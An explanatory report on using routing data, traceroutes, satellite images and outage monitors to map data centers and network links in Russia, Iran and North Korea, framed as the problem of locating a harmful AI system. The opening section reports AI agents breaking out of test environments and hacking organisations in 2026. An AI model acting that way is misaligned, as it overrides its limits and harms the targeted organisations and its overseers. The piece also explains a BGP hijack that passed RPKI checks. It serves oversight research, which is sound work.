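# Open-source mapping of data centers and network links in Russia, Iran and North Korea

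## What outside observers look for, and why these three countries differ

Open-source mapping of computing infrastructure uses public and commercial data to establish which networks and data centers a country has, where they are and who runs them. The data include routing data, outage monitors, internet-wide scans, satellite images and procurement records. Journalists, network engineers and researchers use these sources for purposes such as documenting internet shutdowns and checking whether sanctions work. AI safety raises the more specific problem of locating an AI system that is doing harm and may be running in a state that will not cooperate with outsiders.

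Russia, Iran and North Korea withhold data about their infrastructure and refuse inspection. The question of monitoring them from outside became a practical one in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and hacked other organisations, as Stanciuc reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

### Four separate tasks

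To determine where a harmful system runs, an investigator has to find a facility, estimate its size, identify who uses it, and establish what software runs there. An investigator can complete the first two tasks without making progress on the others, though people often speak of all four as one.

Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, for example, has an estimated 237 megawatts of computing load, according to *Google Omaha*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's public directory of AI data centers. The entry names Google as the owner of the chips but marks the listed user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative", even though the site is in the United States and has regulatory filings that anyone can consult. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, even a perfect analysis of a data center sometimes leaves its users unknown, because AI companies rent capacity from firms such as Oracle and Amazon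 and often keep the arrangements secret.

Software is even harder to identify. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, described an intrusion that an autonomous agent carried out from start to finish. Its staff could reconstruct the timeline from a log of more than 17,000 events, but they could not tell which model had powered the attack, or even whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or one that anyone can download. The attack's control servers also kept moving between public services, so an address in such a log may not lead to the chips running the model.

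Five days later, OpenAI said that its own model had caused the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Anthropic found its three incidents only after reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs, as PBS reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). An operator in a closed state might never look for such incidents, and would have little reason to publish any it found.

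Investigators can start with the network addresses used in a cyberattack and try to trace them to a building, or start with a satellite image of a building and try to identify the software running inside it. Each of the five methods handles part of this work.

| Method | Find a facility | Estimate its size | Identify the user | Establish the software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routing data | No; shows networks, not buildings | No | Names the network's registered operator | No |
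| Outage monitors | No; at best a region | No | Sometimes hints at which networks the state protects | No |
| Internet-wide scans | Rough area of a machine that answers | No | Sometimes | Only programs that answer strangers |
| Satellite images | Yes, if the site is large | Yes, with wide error bars | Rarely | No |
| Procurement records | Sometimes, from a delivery address | Sometimes, from chip counts | Often names a buyer, who may be a front | No |

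In the table, "sometimes" mostly means "if the operator was careless or had nothing to hide". The last column is nearly empty. An internet-wide scan tries to contact every public address on chosen ports (the numbered channels on which programs listen) and records what answers. It can identify a program that replies to connections from anyone, but it can't detect a model that serves one team on a private network or only makes outgoing connections.

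### Addresses, networks and routes

A machine needs a public address to exchange traffic directly with the rest of the internet. In IPv4, the older and still common format, an address is a 32-bit number written as four smaller numbers. In 2015, for example, 175.45.176.15 belonged to one of the servers that answered queries about North Korea's .kp domain.

Networks announce their addresses in prefixes, which are blocks of consecutive addresses. In the prefix 175.45.176.0/24, the number after the slash means that all addresses in the block share the same first 24 bits. The remaining 8 bits allow 256 different addresses.

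An autonomous system (AS) is a network run by one operator and identified by a number. Routers in different autonomous systems use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange lists of the prefixes they can reach. A small network usually pays a larger one, its upstream, to carry its traffic to the rest of the internet. Aben's *The Internet in North Korea* reports that in August 2015 the country's operator, Star Joint Venture (AS131279), had only one upstream, China Unicom (AS4837). Star announced its prefixes to China Unicom, which added its own number and passed the announcements on, so a network on another continent received a path ending in 4837, 131279. Anyone who collects enough of these paths can map which networks depend on which.

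Such a map shows organisations, not cables or buildings. Aben, a data scientist at RIPE NCC (the registry that allocates addresses in Europe and the Middle East), pointed out that BGP does not show whether the link between Star and China Unicom is one physical connection or several, or how much traffic it can carry. Registration is also a weak guide to location, because registries record which organisation holds a block and in which country, but the holder can use the addresses elsewhere. Researchers have found addresses under the name of North Korea's state telecom company inside blocks that the registry had assigned to China.

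Address counts are also a poor measure of computing power. Machines inside a data center normally use private addresses and reach the internet through a gateway, so ten thousand AI chips can share one public address. A country with few addresses could have a large cluster, and millions of addresses may belong only to home routers and phones.

### What a data center contains

Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more buildings near each other that share a hardware owner or operator and run hardware specialised for AI. As a rule of thumb, "near" means less than 10 kilometres apart.

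The chips sit in servers, which sit in racks. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard Nvidia rack that holds 72 AI chips. It is a little over two metres tall, covers about half a square metre of floor, and uses more than 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 American homes. Racks in other data centers commonly use 10 kilowatts. Air cannot remove the heat from 100 kilowatts in so small a space, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water. Equipment outside the building then releases the heat into the atmosphere.

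This is what makes large sites visible from above. Epoch AI looks for three features that in combination distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory:

- cooling equipment, usually rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof
- backup generators, mostly diesel, in a row along the building
- a substation, where the site connects to the electricity grid

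Epoch AI concludes that the largest projects are very hard to keep secret, which seems right for sites of hundreds of megawatts. But ten of the racks described above, with 720 chips in total, need only about one megawatt. That might be enough to run a harmful system, since running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one.

Observers express the size of a site in two ways, as power and as computing capacity. IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment uses, without cooling and other building loads. Epoch AI treats power use as a set of nested layers: the AI chips; the servers around them; all IT equipment, including the switches between servers; and the whole facility. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the ratio of the outermost layer to IT power:

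PUE = total facility power / IT power

Outsiders can usually see a building's power supply or cooling, and they use the ratio to estimate how much power is available to the machines inside. Epoch AI uses peak PUE, the ratio at full capacity, and assumes 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators unless it has better evidence. At a ratio of 1.4, a site that can draw 14 megawatts in total has 10 megawatts for computing. Across the 96 sites in the directory, Epoch AI estimates 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and 19.6 gigawatts of total facility power, a ratio of about 1.3.

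Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak performance. It adds up the peak speed of all the AI chips at a site, in 8-bit operations per second, and divides by the speed of one H100, about 1.98 × 10¹⁵. The unit lets analysts compare sites that use different chips.

A data center's power does not by itself determine its computing capacity. The largest known AI data center by IT power, Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws 1,037 megawatts and has an estimated 818,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, draws only 946 megawatts but has an estimated 1,112,000. New Carlisle therefore uses roughly 1.27 kilowatts per H100e, and Memphis 0.85. An observer who knows a site's power but not its chips can be off by half, even when comparing two modern American facilities. The error could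 be larger in a country that buys its chips through intermediaries or uses older ones.

### Three countries, three problems

Observers have many sources to draw on when they map data centers in the United States. Epoch AI finds most sites through company announcements, news reports and existing databases, then turns to satellite images and to building and air-quality permits. Even so, it estimates that its directory, in which most sites are American, covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

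Observers have far fewer permits to read in a closed state, and they need to check its announcements, as they do elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared official accounts with images of two sites, one in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and found inconsistencies at both.

North Korea's public network is small enough to watch in full. Aben counted 1,024 addresses for 24.9 million people in 2015, all of them under Star Joint Venture; the country's routes abroad have changed since. A scanner can try them all in seconds, and a monitor can detect at once when they vanish. But this complete view is little help in finding computers, because North Korea also runs a domestic network that outsiders cannot reach, and a machine on it leaves no trace in BGP. Aben also doubted that the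 leadership would register all its links under its own name, and looked for others. Two Chinese prefixes dropped out at nearly the same time as the North Korean ones around August 20, 2015, which might have pointed to a shared connection, but they showed no such pattern in the August 10 outage. Because the network reveals so little, observers have to rely mostly on satellite images and evidence of hardware imports. Neither would help if a North Korean team rented or stole computing time in another country.

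Iran has a large and varied network, with mobile operators, universities, banks, hosting companies and millions of public addresses. Its international traffic passes through gateways that state bodies run, so routing data can show the points of control quite well. Scans can find many machines while the gateways are open. But the government can also use the gateways to cut the country off while domestic services keep working, as it has done repeatedly, so an address that stops answering may belong to a machine that is running normally. Outage monitors can identify the networks that stay connected during a shutdown, which are presumably the ones the state cares about most, but this gives only indirect evidence of where the computers are.

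Of the three countries, Russia most resembles the United States. It has thousands of autonomous systems, many links across its borders, and a commercial data center industry that sells rack space and cloud computing. Companies publish addresses, floor plans and power figures to attract customers, so an observer can sometimes find a facility and estimate its size by checking a brochure against a satellite image. But scans return far more machines than anyone can investigate, and a commercial building may house hundreds of tenants, some of whom rent through resellers. Company filings and purchase records are more useful here than in North Korea because more companies file them, though sanctions give buyers a reason to hide. A harmful system could run in a well-known commercial data center, on servers whose owner does not know what the customer is doing with them.

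## Routing data and the cables beneath it

A network must announce its routes to receive traffic from the rest of the internet, and outsiders can record those announcements. A closed state can therefore hide its buildings and purchases more easily than it can hide which foreign carriers it depends on.

### How an announcement spreads

Suppose Star Joint Venture, North Korea's only internet provider, announces 175.45.176.0/24, the prefix that contains its .kp servers. Its router sends a message to each neighbouring network with which it has a BGP session. The message contains the prefix and the AS path, a list of network numbers that so far includes only Star's own, 131279.

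The neighbour checks the route against its filters, compares it with any other route it has to the same prefix, and picks the best. It then puts its number in front of 131279 and sends the longer path to its own neighbours, which repeat the procedure. A router that finds its own network's number in an incoming path discards the route, since the traffic would otherwise loop. If Star stops announcing the prefix, withdrawals spread the same way.

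Each network passes on only the route it has picked. A second route, for instance through another country, can sit unused in a router for years, and networks further along will not receive it until the first route fails.

Money also affects who receives which routes. A network normally announces its customers' routes to everyone, because customers pay for the traffic. It announces routes from a provider, or from a peer (a network with which it exchanges traffic for free), only to its customers. Otherwise it would carry traffic between two other companies without being paid by either. Analysts use these practices to infer business relationships from paths, but they also hide many links. For example, a peering link between two Iranian hosting companies normally appears only in the routing tables of those companies and their customers.

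### What the collectors record

A route collector takes part in BGP sessions like any other router but carries no traffic. The two main public projects are RouteViews, which began at the University of Oregon, and RIPE NCC's Routing Information Service (RIS). According to RIPE RIS's *Route collectors*, most RIS collectors are at internet exchange points, where many networks connect to one another. Others use "multi-hop" sessions, which let a network anywhere in the world send them its routes.

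RouteViews was receiving full routing tables from 277 networks in January 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *Route Views*. It archives a snapshot of the tables about every two hours and the changes every 15 minutes. The archive, which goes back to 1997, is about 50 terabytes compressed, according to Paeps in *The RouteViews Project Update*. A router in Japan had 1,058,575 entries in its IPv4 table on June 20, 2026, according to the *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026) from APNIC, the address registry for Asia and the Pacific. North Korea normally accounts for four of those entries.

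Collectors miss every route that does not reach the networks that feed them, as *Is Crunching Public Data the Right Approach to Detect BGP Hijacks?* (2025) points out. *Beyond the Next Hop* (2026) studied routes that conflicted with their holders' published authorizations, and repeated the analysis with some of its 53 collectors left out at random. With two collectors missing, the median share of prefixes that lost at least one visible path was 66%. With 22 missing, it was 94%. Even then, only 1.6% of prefixes lost a visible origin, meaning a network that announces the prefix as its own. So an analyst can be fairly confident about who announces a prefix, but should assume that some of the routes to it are missing from the data.

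Adding collectors makes more routes visible. RouteViews added eight in 2025, in places such as Costa Rica and Manila, and looks for networks that are well connected in their region, according to APNIC's *All the new things* (2026). For North Korea, though, the networks with the best view are Star itself and its immediate neighbours.

### One North Korean path, hop by hop

In October 2017, when news spread of a second internet link to North Korea, Bortzmeyer (2017), in *Deuxième lien Internet pour la Corée du Nord, ça se voit où ?*, showed how anyone could check the story with public tools. A query to RouteViews for 175.45.176.0/24 returned this path:

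54728 6939 701 4837 131279

The path starts at the right-hand end. Star (131279) announced the prefix to China Unicom (4837). China Unicom passed it to Verizon (701), and Verizon to Hurricane Electric (6939), another American carrier. Hurricane Electric passed it to network 54728, which reported it to RouteViews. Packets for North Korea would travel the other way, from left to right.

By March 2025 another network sat between Star and China Unicom. In *North Korea Downed by Faulty ROA*, Madory, director of internet analysis at the US network monitoring company Kentik, lists the first three networks on the route as 131279 (Star), 134544 (Cenbong International Holdings) and 4837 (China Unicom). IPinfo's *Autonomous System details* gives the address for Cenbong's prefixes as a seventh-floor unit on Mong Kok Road in Hong Kong. Cenbong has two upstreams, China Unicom and the Hong Kong provider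 HKBN, and Star is its only customer. It has no websites on its IP addresses.

That profile suggests the company exists mainly to connect North Korea. Routing data do not show who owns it, though Hong Kong company records might. The HKBN link could serve as a backup for Star, but Cenbong may use it only for its own 1,792 addresses.

Traceroute can check the announced path. It sends packets that expire after one hop, two hops and so on, and records which router reports each expiry. IPinfo's *AS number details* includes a trace from Hong Kong to a North Korean address. The packets crossed China Telecom, China Unicom and then a router at 103.35.255.254 before they reached Star. IPinfo does not label that router, but it is probably Cenbong's, because Cenbong announces the three address blocks just below it. This fits the path Madory gives.

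The trace is weaker evidence of where the target machine is. One address registered to Star answers a probe in Hong Kong within 6.39 milliseconds, too fast for the machine to be in Pyongyang.

### The Russian link, and packets that did not use it

The second link that Bortzmeyer was checking had appeared on October 1, 2017. 38 North's *Russia Provides New Internet Connection to North Korea* (2017) reported that routes through TransTeleCom, a subsidiary of Russia's railway operator, entered the routing databases at 09:08 UTC. Until then, all traffic had gone through China Unicom, except for about a year starting in 2012, when Star also had a satellite link through Intelsat.

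Bortzmeyer downloaded the RouteViews file for that quarter of an hour, searched it for Star's number and found an announcement timestamped 09:07:51. It covered three of the four North Korean prefixes, with the path 18106 20485 131279, where 20485 is TransTeleCom's number. The announcement was solid documentary evidence of a new route, and anyone could repeat the search.

Packets did not always use the route. On October 3 Bortzmeyer ran traceroutes from measurement devices inside TransTeleCom's network. Instead of sending packets for 175.45.176.15 directly to North Korea, TransTeleCom handed them to Level 3, an American carrier, and they continued through Verizon to China Unicom. A day later TransTeleCom was announcing only 175.45.178.0/24, and packets for that prefix went directly from TransTeleCom to Star. Bortzmeyer thought the link might be a backup against Chinese sanctions, or that engineers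 might still be setting it up.

Public routing data do not show capacity, so Bortzmeyer considered one news article's claim that the Russian link provided 60% of North Korea's capacity to be probably pure speculation. But an analyst with only the BGP data from October 1 would have concluded that Russia was now carrying a large part of the country's traffic.

The link was unsteady at first but lasted. IPinfo and CAIDA, an internet measurement centre in San Diego, both list Cenbong and TransTeleCom as Star's two upstreams. CAIDA finds no peers or customers for Star. It has no access to the contracts, so it infers the relationships. Networks normally give their providers only their own routes and those of their customers. TransTeleCom, for example, passes Star's routes to larger carriers from which it buys service, such as Cogent, so Star must be a customer of TransTeleCom.

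CAIDA applies this kind of reasoning to routing tables and traceroutes from the whole internet. Its dataset has just under 500,000 relationships between pairs of networks, according to *Peering Partner Recommendation for ISPs using Machine Learning* (2025). "Customer" in such a dataset describes how routes spread. The data doesn't show whether North Korea pays Russia for the service, or how much. According to 38 North, TransTeleCom's only public explanation was a 2009 agreement with North Korea's state telecom company.

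### The authorization error of March 2025

An accident on March 18, 2025 gave outsiders a better view of both links than they usually have. It involved the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), a system of cryptographic certificates that tie blocks of addresses to their holders. A holder can publish a Route Origin Authorization (ROA), which names a prefix, the network allowed to announce it and, optionally, a maximum prefix length. A /24 prefix is longer than a /22 but contains fewer addresses. There were 344,209 ROAs worldwide at the end of 2025, 23% more than a year earlier, according to *RPKI's 2025 Year in Review*, a post on the NANOG network operators' mailing list.

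Networks that use the system compare each route they receive with the published ROAs. The check has three possible results:

- valid, if a ROA covers the prefix, names the right origin and allows the length
- invalid, if at least one ROA covers the prefix but none matches the route
- not found, if no ROA covers the prefix

Networks that do the check usually reject invalid routes and accept those with the result "not found". North Korea had never had a ROA, so its routes had always been accepted as "not found".

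At 09:30:15 UTC that Tuesday, APNIC signed North Korea's first ROA, with a maximum length of 22. A /22 holds 1,024 addresses, the country's total, but Star announced them as four /24s. These exceeded the maximum length, so all four routes became invalid, which would not have happened without a ROA.

The effects began at 09:36. Madory measured them by counting how many of the networks that feed RouteViews still had a route to each prefix. For 175.45.176.0/24, the count fell quickly and settled at around 100. The Swedish carrier Arelion was the first to drop the route, which removed it from almost a hundred of those networks. GTT and Verizon soon followed. Many networks briefly went through Cogent instead, until Cogent also began to reject the route. Telecom Italia Sparkle, Hurricane Electric and Orange never dropped it, so the country remained reachable from part of the internet.

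The count is a rough measure of lost reach, because a small provider and a national carrier each count as one source. But the order of events shows that networks briefly fell back on Cogent, a path they had not been using. Such backups are normally hidden, and no outside researcher would be allowed to cause an outage to reveal them.

The prefix 175.45.177.0/24 behaved differently. Its largest early losses were through PCCW, based in Hong Kong, and the American carrier Zayo, and Cogent was the last carrier to drop out. Madory's explanation is that the internet reached this prefix only through Russia, and 175.45.176.0/24 only through China. IPinfo's probes are consistent with this, since the address it lists in 175.45.177.0/24 answers from Vladivostok and the one in 175.45.176.0/24 answers from Hong Kong.

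North Korea has two links, but they did not automatically back each other up for these prefixes. If the Chinese link failed, the .kp servers in 175.45.176.0/24 would be unreachable until Star announced that prefix through Russia.

This might help explain an outage that NK News' *North Korea could cut itself off from global internet* describes, in which North Korean websites disappeared after the country lost its Russian routes but kept its Chinese ones. If the prefixes were divided the same way at the time, it would explain only part of the outage, because seven of the ten North Korean addresses that host the most domains in IPinfo's list are in the prefix that uses China. The cybersecurity researcher Junade Ali thought power shortages were the more likely cause, while another expert took later changes in the routes as a sign that the country might be preparing to leave the global internet,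 and routing data are consistent with either reading.

Madory thought the faulty ROA was more likely a mistake than an attack. Hundreds of routes are invalid at any given time, nearly all because of errors, and the most common error he finds is a maximum length that is too short. There was a precedent for an attack, however. In 2024 someone got into the registry account of Orange España, Spain's second-largest mobile operator, and published false ROAs that caused an outage.

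After more than 16 hours, North Korea published additional ROAs, and all four routes became valid. Madory writes that deleting the maximum length would also have worked, but this seems wrong for a ROA that names the /22. Under the standard, a ROA without a maximum length authorizes only the exact prefix it names, so the four /24s would have stayed invalid.

### Forged paths

A generous maximum length creates the opposite risk. Hetzner, a German hosting company, had authorized announcements from its block 162.55.0.0/16 down to a length of 24. An attacker announced a /24 from inside the block and wrote Hetzner's number at the origin end of the path. Ipregistry's *A 33-Hour BGP Hijack Passed RPKI, Fooled Let's Encrypt, and Shipped Malware* gives the path that most collectors recorded:

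29504 15935 6204 62390 24940

Read from the right, the path begins with a step the attacker made up, in which Hetzner (24940) announced the prefix to 62390. Hetzner's routers were not involved. The path then shows 62390 passing the route to 6204, the first real carrier to accept it. The check covers only the origin and the prefix length, so it returned "valid", and the false path was in the records of 584 collector peers within a minute.

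An attacker can also obtain service under someone else's network number. APNIC's *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026) describes a case in which someone used forged identity documents to persuade a multinational provider to accept routes under another organisation's number.

A link seen for only a few hours is weak evidence. Years of records from many collectors, like those for Star and China Unicom, are much harder to fake, and a traceroute can sometimes expose an invented hop. But an operator can connect a machine quietly without forging anything, by renting addresses from an ordinary hosting company. The path will then show the hosting company's real AS number.

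### Iran's gateways and Russia's many exits

The same method works for larger countries but requires more counting. An analyst takes every recorded path that ends in one of the country's networks, finds where the network numbers change from foreign to domestic, and tallies the pairs of networks that meet there. The foreign networks in these pairs are the country's upstreams and foreign peers, and the domestic ones are its gateways.

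Very few domestic networks appear in Iran's tally. Paths to Iranian banks, universities and mobile operators nearly all enter the country through the state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (AS49666 and AS48159). Most of the rest go through IPM, a state research institute (AS6736). More foreign networks appear, because the state company buys from several carriers abroad. Losing one of those carriers therefore does much less damage than shutting down the gateway. Routing data show who can order a shutdown, but they show less reliably when one has happened, since a gateway can keep announcing routes while it drops the traffic, as happened in some of Iran's shutdowns.

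Star is a similar gateway in North Korea, but it is also the country's only public network. Each Iranian network behind the gateways has its own number and prefixes, so an observer can use the collectors' records to list organisations to investigate. North Korean data do not provide such a list.

Russia has no comparable bottleneck. Its thousands of networks connect abroad through several competing backbones, such as Rostelecom and TransTeleCom, many of which have several foreign carriers. Madory's breakdown of a single North Korean prefix shows at least three upstreams for TransTeleCom alone: PCCW, Zayo and Cogent. It also includes a grey band of connections too faint to label, mostly free peering links that appear in data from only a few RouteViews sources. Any count of Russia's foreign links from public data is therefore a minimum, and the true number could be far higher.

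Such a tally also defines borders by where networks are registered, which may not match the borders on the ground. When Bortzmeyer traced a route from a home connection in France to North Korea, the last labelled router before TransTeleCom belonged to PCCW and had a name that suggests Frankfurt. A Russian carrier can rent space in a German exchange and connect to foreign carriers there. A map of networks would show this as a link into Russia, though the cable between the companies may only cross a single room in Germany.

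### From routes to cables

To find the cable itself, an observer needs other evidence. Railways are a good place to start because they offer a continuous strip of land under one owner. TransTeleCom built its network from fiber along Russia's railways, and in 2017 a map on its website showed a line from Vladivostok to the North Korean border. The only crossing between the two countries is the Friendship Bridge, which carries the railway over the Tumen River from Khasan in Russia to Tumangang in North Korea. 38 North therefore concluded that the cable is "presumably" there. The map documents fiber only as far as the border, so the bridge is an inference, though a strong one.

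Delays in Bortzmeyer's traceroute fit this route. Packets took about 130 milliseconds to travel from Moscow to the last TransTeleCom router before North Korea and back. Light in a fiber along the 9,300 kilometres of the Trans-Siberian Railway would take about 93 milliseconds for the round trip.

Photographs provide more direct evidence. The flyingpenguin blog post *From 2026 Berlin Power Outage to 2014 Sony Hack* says that its author followed the railway to the same crossing two and a half years before the link went live, and found pictures of cables on a pole, running across the bridge into North Korea. This is the author's own account, and a photograph of a cable doesn't show whether it carries internet traffic, telephone calls or railway signals. But together with the carrier's map and the routes of October 2017, it makes the bridge route about as certain as public evidence is likely to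 make it.

The evidence is thinner inside North Korea. In December 2025 the blog North Korean Internet, which had also been the first to report the faulty ROA, published a reconstruction of the country's fiber routes based on a slide shown to the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Aviation is a sensible place to look because even a secretive state has to tell its neighbours how its air traffic controllers communicate. The slide is documentary evidence, but the course of the cables on the ground is a reconstruction, and the post assumes that they are buried.

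That assumption matters to anyone trying to confirm the routes from satellite images. A good image may show a row of poles or a fresh trench, but usually not a cable buried years ago. The cables on the bridge hang from a pole, according to flyingpenguin, but a river crossing is a poor guide to how cables are laid elsewhere. Even an exact map of the routes would show only where a data center could connect, because most buildings along a fiber route have nothing to do with computing.

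### Links that stay out of BGP

A prefix can vanish from the collectors while machines in it still answer. Aben noticed this during the North Korean outages of August 2015, when the collectors lost all four prefixes, yet in one outage between 20% and 35% of test queries to the two .kp name servers still received a reply. Aben suggested that a few networks near North Korea still had working routes which they did not pass on. Another possibility was that someone had set up fake servers to answer the queries. Traceroutes supported the first explanation, since they showed that several networks could still reach the servers. An observer who relied on the collectors alone would have reported that the country was completely offline.

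Conversely, a route can stay in every table while the link it describes is too full to use, because BGP carries no information about traffic volume. In October 2026 more than 40 official North Korean websites suffered outages over 32 hours, according to AsiaOne's *North Korean internet was hit by DDoS cyberattack, network monitoring firm says* (2026). Madory attributed the outages to a flood of hostile traffic from countries such as Vietnam and Venezuela, based on Kentik's traffic measurements, which covered only part of the traffic reaching the country.

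Many links never involve BGP with the outside world. A company can lease a fiber between two of its buildings and run a private network over it, and a ministry can do the same between cities. North Korea's domestic network, Kwangmyong, is also separate from the public internet, so a computing cluster on it could exchange large amounts of data with its users without changing the country's four routes.

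## Outage monitors and what a shutdown reveals

Outage monitors measure traffic or check whether machines still respond, because routing data don't show whether any traffic gets through. These monitors faced a hard test between June 2025 and May 2026, when Iran cut itself off from the global internet three times, the last time for almost three months.

### Five signals

Internet Outage Detection and Analysis (IODA), a project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, publishes three main signals for countries, regions and individual networks. *Destination Unreachable* (Bischof, Pitcher and colleagues, 2023) describes how IODA computes them.

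For BGP, IODA counts the visible /24 blocks every five minutes. A block is visible if at least half of the networks that send collectors a full routing table have a route to it. For active probing, IODA pings about 4.2 million /24 blocks at least once every ten minutes and counts the blocks that seem to be up. A ping is a small packet that most devices echo back. A block can stay in the count even if only a few of its machines respond.

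The third signal comes from a "telescope", a range of about 500,000 unused IP addresses. Packets that arrive there are unsolicited and typically come from infected computers or scanners. IODA counts the different addresses in each country that send them. If the count collapses, the country's machines have probably lost their connection to the outside.

IODA issues an alert when a signal falls below a fixed share of its recent median:

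- BGP: 99% of the median for the previous 24 hours
- active probing: 80% of the median for the previous seven days
- telescope: 25% of the median for the previous seven days

In a country with 10,000 visible blocks, the loss of 101 triggers a BGP alert. The telescope count is so erratic that it has to fall by three-quarters to trigger one. IODA's staff check alerts by hand and list an outage if two signals drop together, or if one drops and an outside source confirms it. They also look for the same drop in unrelated countries, which would suggest a fault in IODA's own equipment.

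This procedure misses many shutdowns. *Gaps in the Record* (Cheek, Bischof and colleagues, 2026) compares IODA's list with a record of government-ordered shutdowns kept by the digital-rights group Access Now. IODA listed at least one matching event for 60% of the countries with a national shutdown in 2021, but for only 20.6% in 2024. In a few cases, alerts fired but staff did not write them up. Other shutdowns were harder to detect. During the war in Sudan, the active-probing signal fell from 90% to 40% over six days, with no sudden drop. In Senegal in 2023, two providers lost nearly all their traffic, but the national total barely changed.

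Two companies supply the other signals. Cloudflare delivers web pages for many sites and runs a public DNS resolver, which translates site names into addresses, so it can count requests from each country. Kentik collects flow records from the networks that use its software. In these records, routers summarise who sent how much data to whom. Aceto, Persico and Pescapè (2026), in *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*, compared these sources with IODA's and with confidential traffic data from a carrier that serves Iran's state gateway. The signals other than BGP agreed well on when the country went offline.

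Cloudflare has no record of visits to sites that do not use it, and a government that blocked only Cloudflare would cause the same drop in Cloudflare's data as a full shutdown. Kentik misses traffic that does not cross its customers' networks. A machine that serves only users inside the country normally does not appear in either company's data.

### Three shutdowns in twelve months

*Insights into an Iranian Internet Shutdown*, by Anonymous, Niere and colleagues, gives a rare view from inside Iran in June 2025. The team had rented a server there to study censorship, and lost contact with it when the shutdown began. The timeline below combines their record with Cloudflare's figures from Belson's *What we know about Iran’s Internet shutdown* (2026) and from Cloudflare's account of the restoration in May. It also uses Kentik's figures from Madory's *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (2026)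 and *Internet and Airstrikes* (2026), and draws on *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026) by Filterwatch, a digital-rights project that follows Iran.

| Time (UTC) | What happened | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 18, 2025, 13:00 to 20:00 | Traffic falls to near zero; the rented server goes silent between 13:10 and 14:00 | Anonymous and colleagues |
| June 21 to 25 | Traffic partly recovers, but the server answers again only on June 25 | Anonymous and colleagues |
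| January 8, 2026, 11:42 | The state gateway company starts to withdraw IPv6 routes | Madory |
| January 8, 11:50 | Announced IPv6 space drops by 98.5% | Belson |
| January 8, 16:30 to 17:00 | Traffic falls by nearly 90% | Belson |
| January 8, 18:45 | Traffic is close to zero; about 98% of IPv4 space keeps its routes | Madory |
| January 27 | Traffic returns, after brief recoveries on January 21 and 25 | Cloudflare |
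| February 28, 07:06 | Most traffic stops again | Madory |
| February 28, 10:30, to March 1, 12:30 | More than 20 small networks lose routes, about 3% of Iran's announced space | Filterwatch |
| February 28, 11:47 | Part of the remaining traffic stops | Madory |
| May 26, 11:00 | Traffic starts to recover, and reaches 40% of the year's maximum that day | Cloudflare |

Iran used to rely more on withdrawing routes to shut down its internet. In *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026) calculated what share of the country's registered IPv4 prefixes had a route during each shutdown. In November 2019, the share fell from 85% to 55%. During the 2026 shutdown, it stayed within a few percentage points of normal while the gateway silently discarded packets.

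According to Madory, the government kept the routes up so that it could still let some traffic through. Nobody can reach a network without routes, but if the routes stay up, the gateway can block all traffic except that of approved users or services, which is known as whitelisting. IODA's *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) dates the first national shutdown of this kind to June 2025.

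Routes for IPv6, the newer address format, began to disappear almost five hours before traffic collapsed on January 8, so anyone watching them had a warning. Kentik puts IPv6 at less than 1% of the data entering Iran, so its loss hardly affected total volume. Cloudflare, which counted requests by human users rather than data volume, had measured its share at about 12%. Filterwatch thinks the government wanted to push users onto IPv4, where its filters work better. The data are consistent with that motive but do not prove it. Iran was still announcing almost no IPv6 space in late May, so the same warning could not have come before the February shutdown.

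QUIC, a newer protocol for web traffic, may be a more useful early sign of a shutdown. The June researchers tested 9,000 domains from their server and found that QUIC failed for one of them in early June and for all of them just before the shutdown. On the mobile network IranCell, the share of requests using HTTP/3, which runs over QUIC, fell from as much as 40% to 5% on December 31, eight days before the January shutdown. These are only two cases, but a monitor could watch for similar failures.

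The end of a shutdown is harder to date than its start, because the signals recover at different times. By the week of January 26, the number of Iranian addresses that answered pings was within a few percent of normal. But on February 12, according to Filterwatch, traffic was still only 58.9% of its earlier level. Users could open far fewer foreign services than before, even though their machines were reachable again.

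Outside monitors also miss the domestic network, on which Iranian banks, messaging apps and government services can run without foreign connections. Madory helped map it from inside the country in 2012 and found that it used private addresses beginning with 10, which nobody outside can reach. IODA does not measure it because volunteers in Iran would have to take serious risks. The outside signals looked much the same in January and after February 28, but users reported that the domestic network went down with everything else the first time and had only minor disruptions the second.

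### Were routes withdrawn on February 28?

According to Lantern (2026), a summary of an online discussion, IODA found that Iran carried out the February shutdown by withdrawing its routes. But Kentik and IODA itself describe IPv4 routing as largely unaffected. Cloudflare also found stable IPv4 announcements over the whole period, although it recorded a sharp drop on the first day.

The drop in routes cannot have caused the shutdown, because it began at 10:30 UTC, more than three hours after most of Iran's traffic had stopped. It affected more than 20 small networks, and nearly all of it traces back to their shared upstream provider, Respina Networks. The largest operators kept announcing their routes. On March 3, when Respina's customers were back, 86.0% of Iran's registered prefixes had a route, compared with 87.6% in early January.

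IODA's alert rule may explain the confusion. A 3% loss is tiny for a national shutdown, but it is three times the loss that triggers a BGP alert. Someone who saw the alert alongside the collapse in traffic could easily have assumed that the BGP loss caused the collapse.

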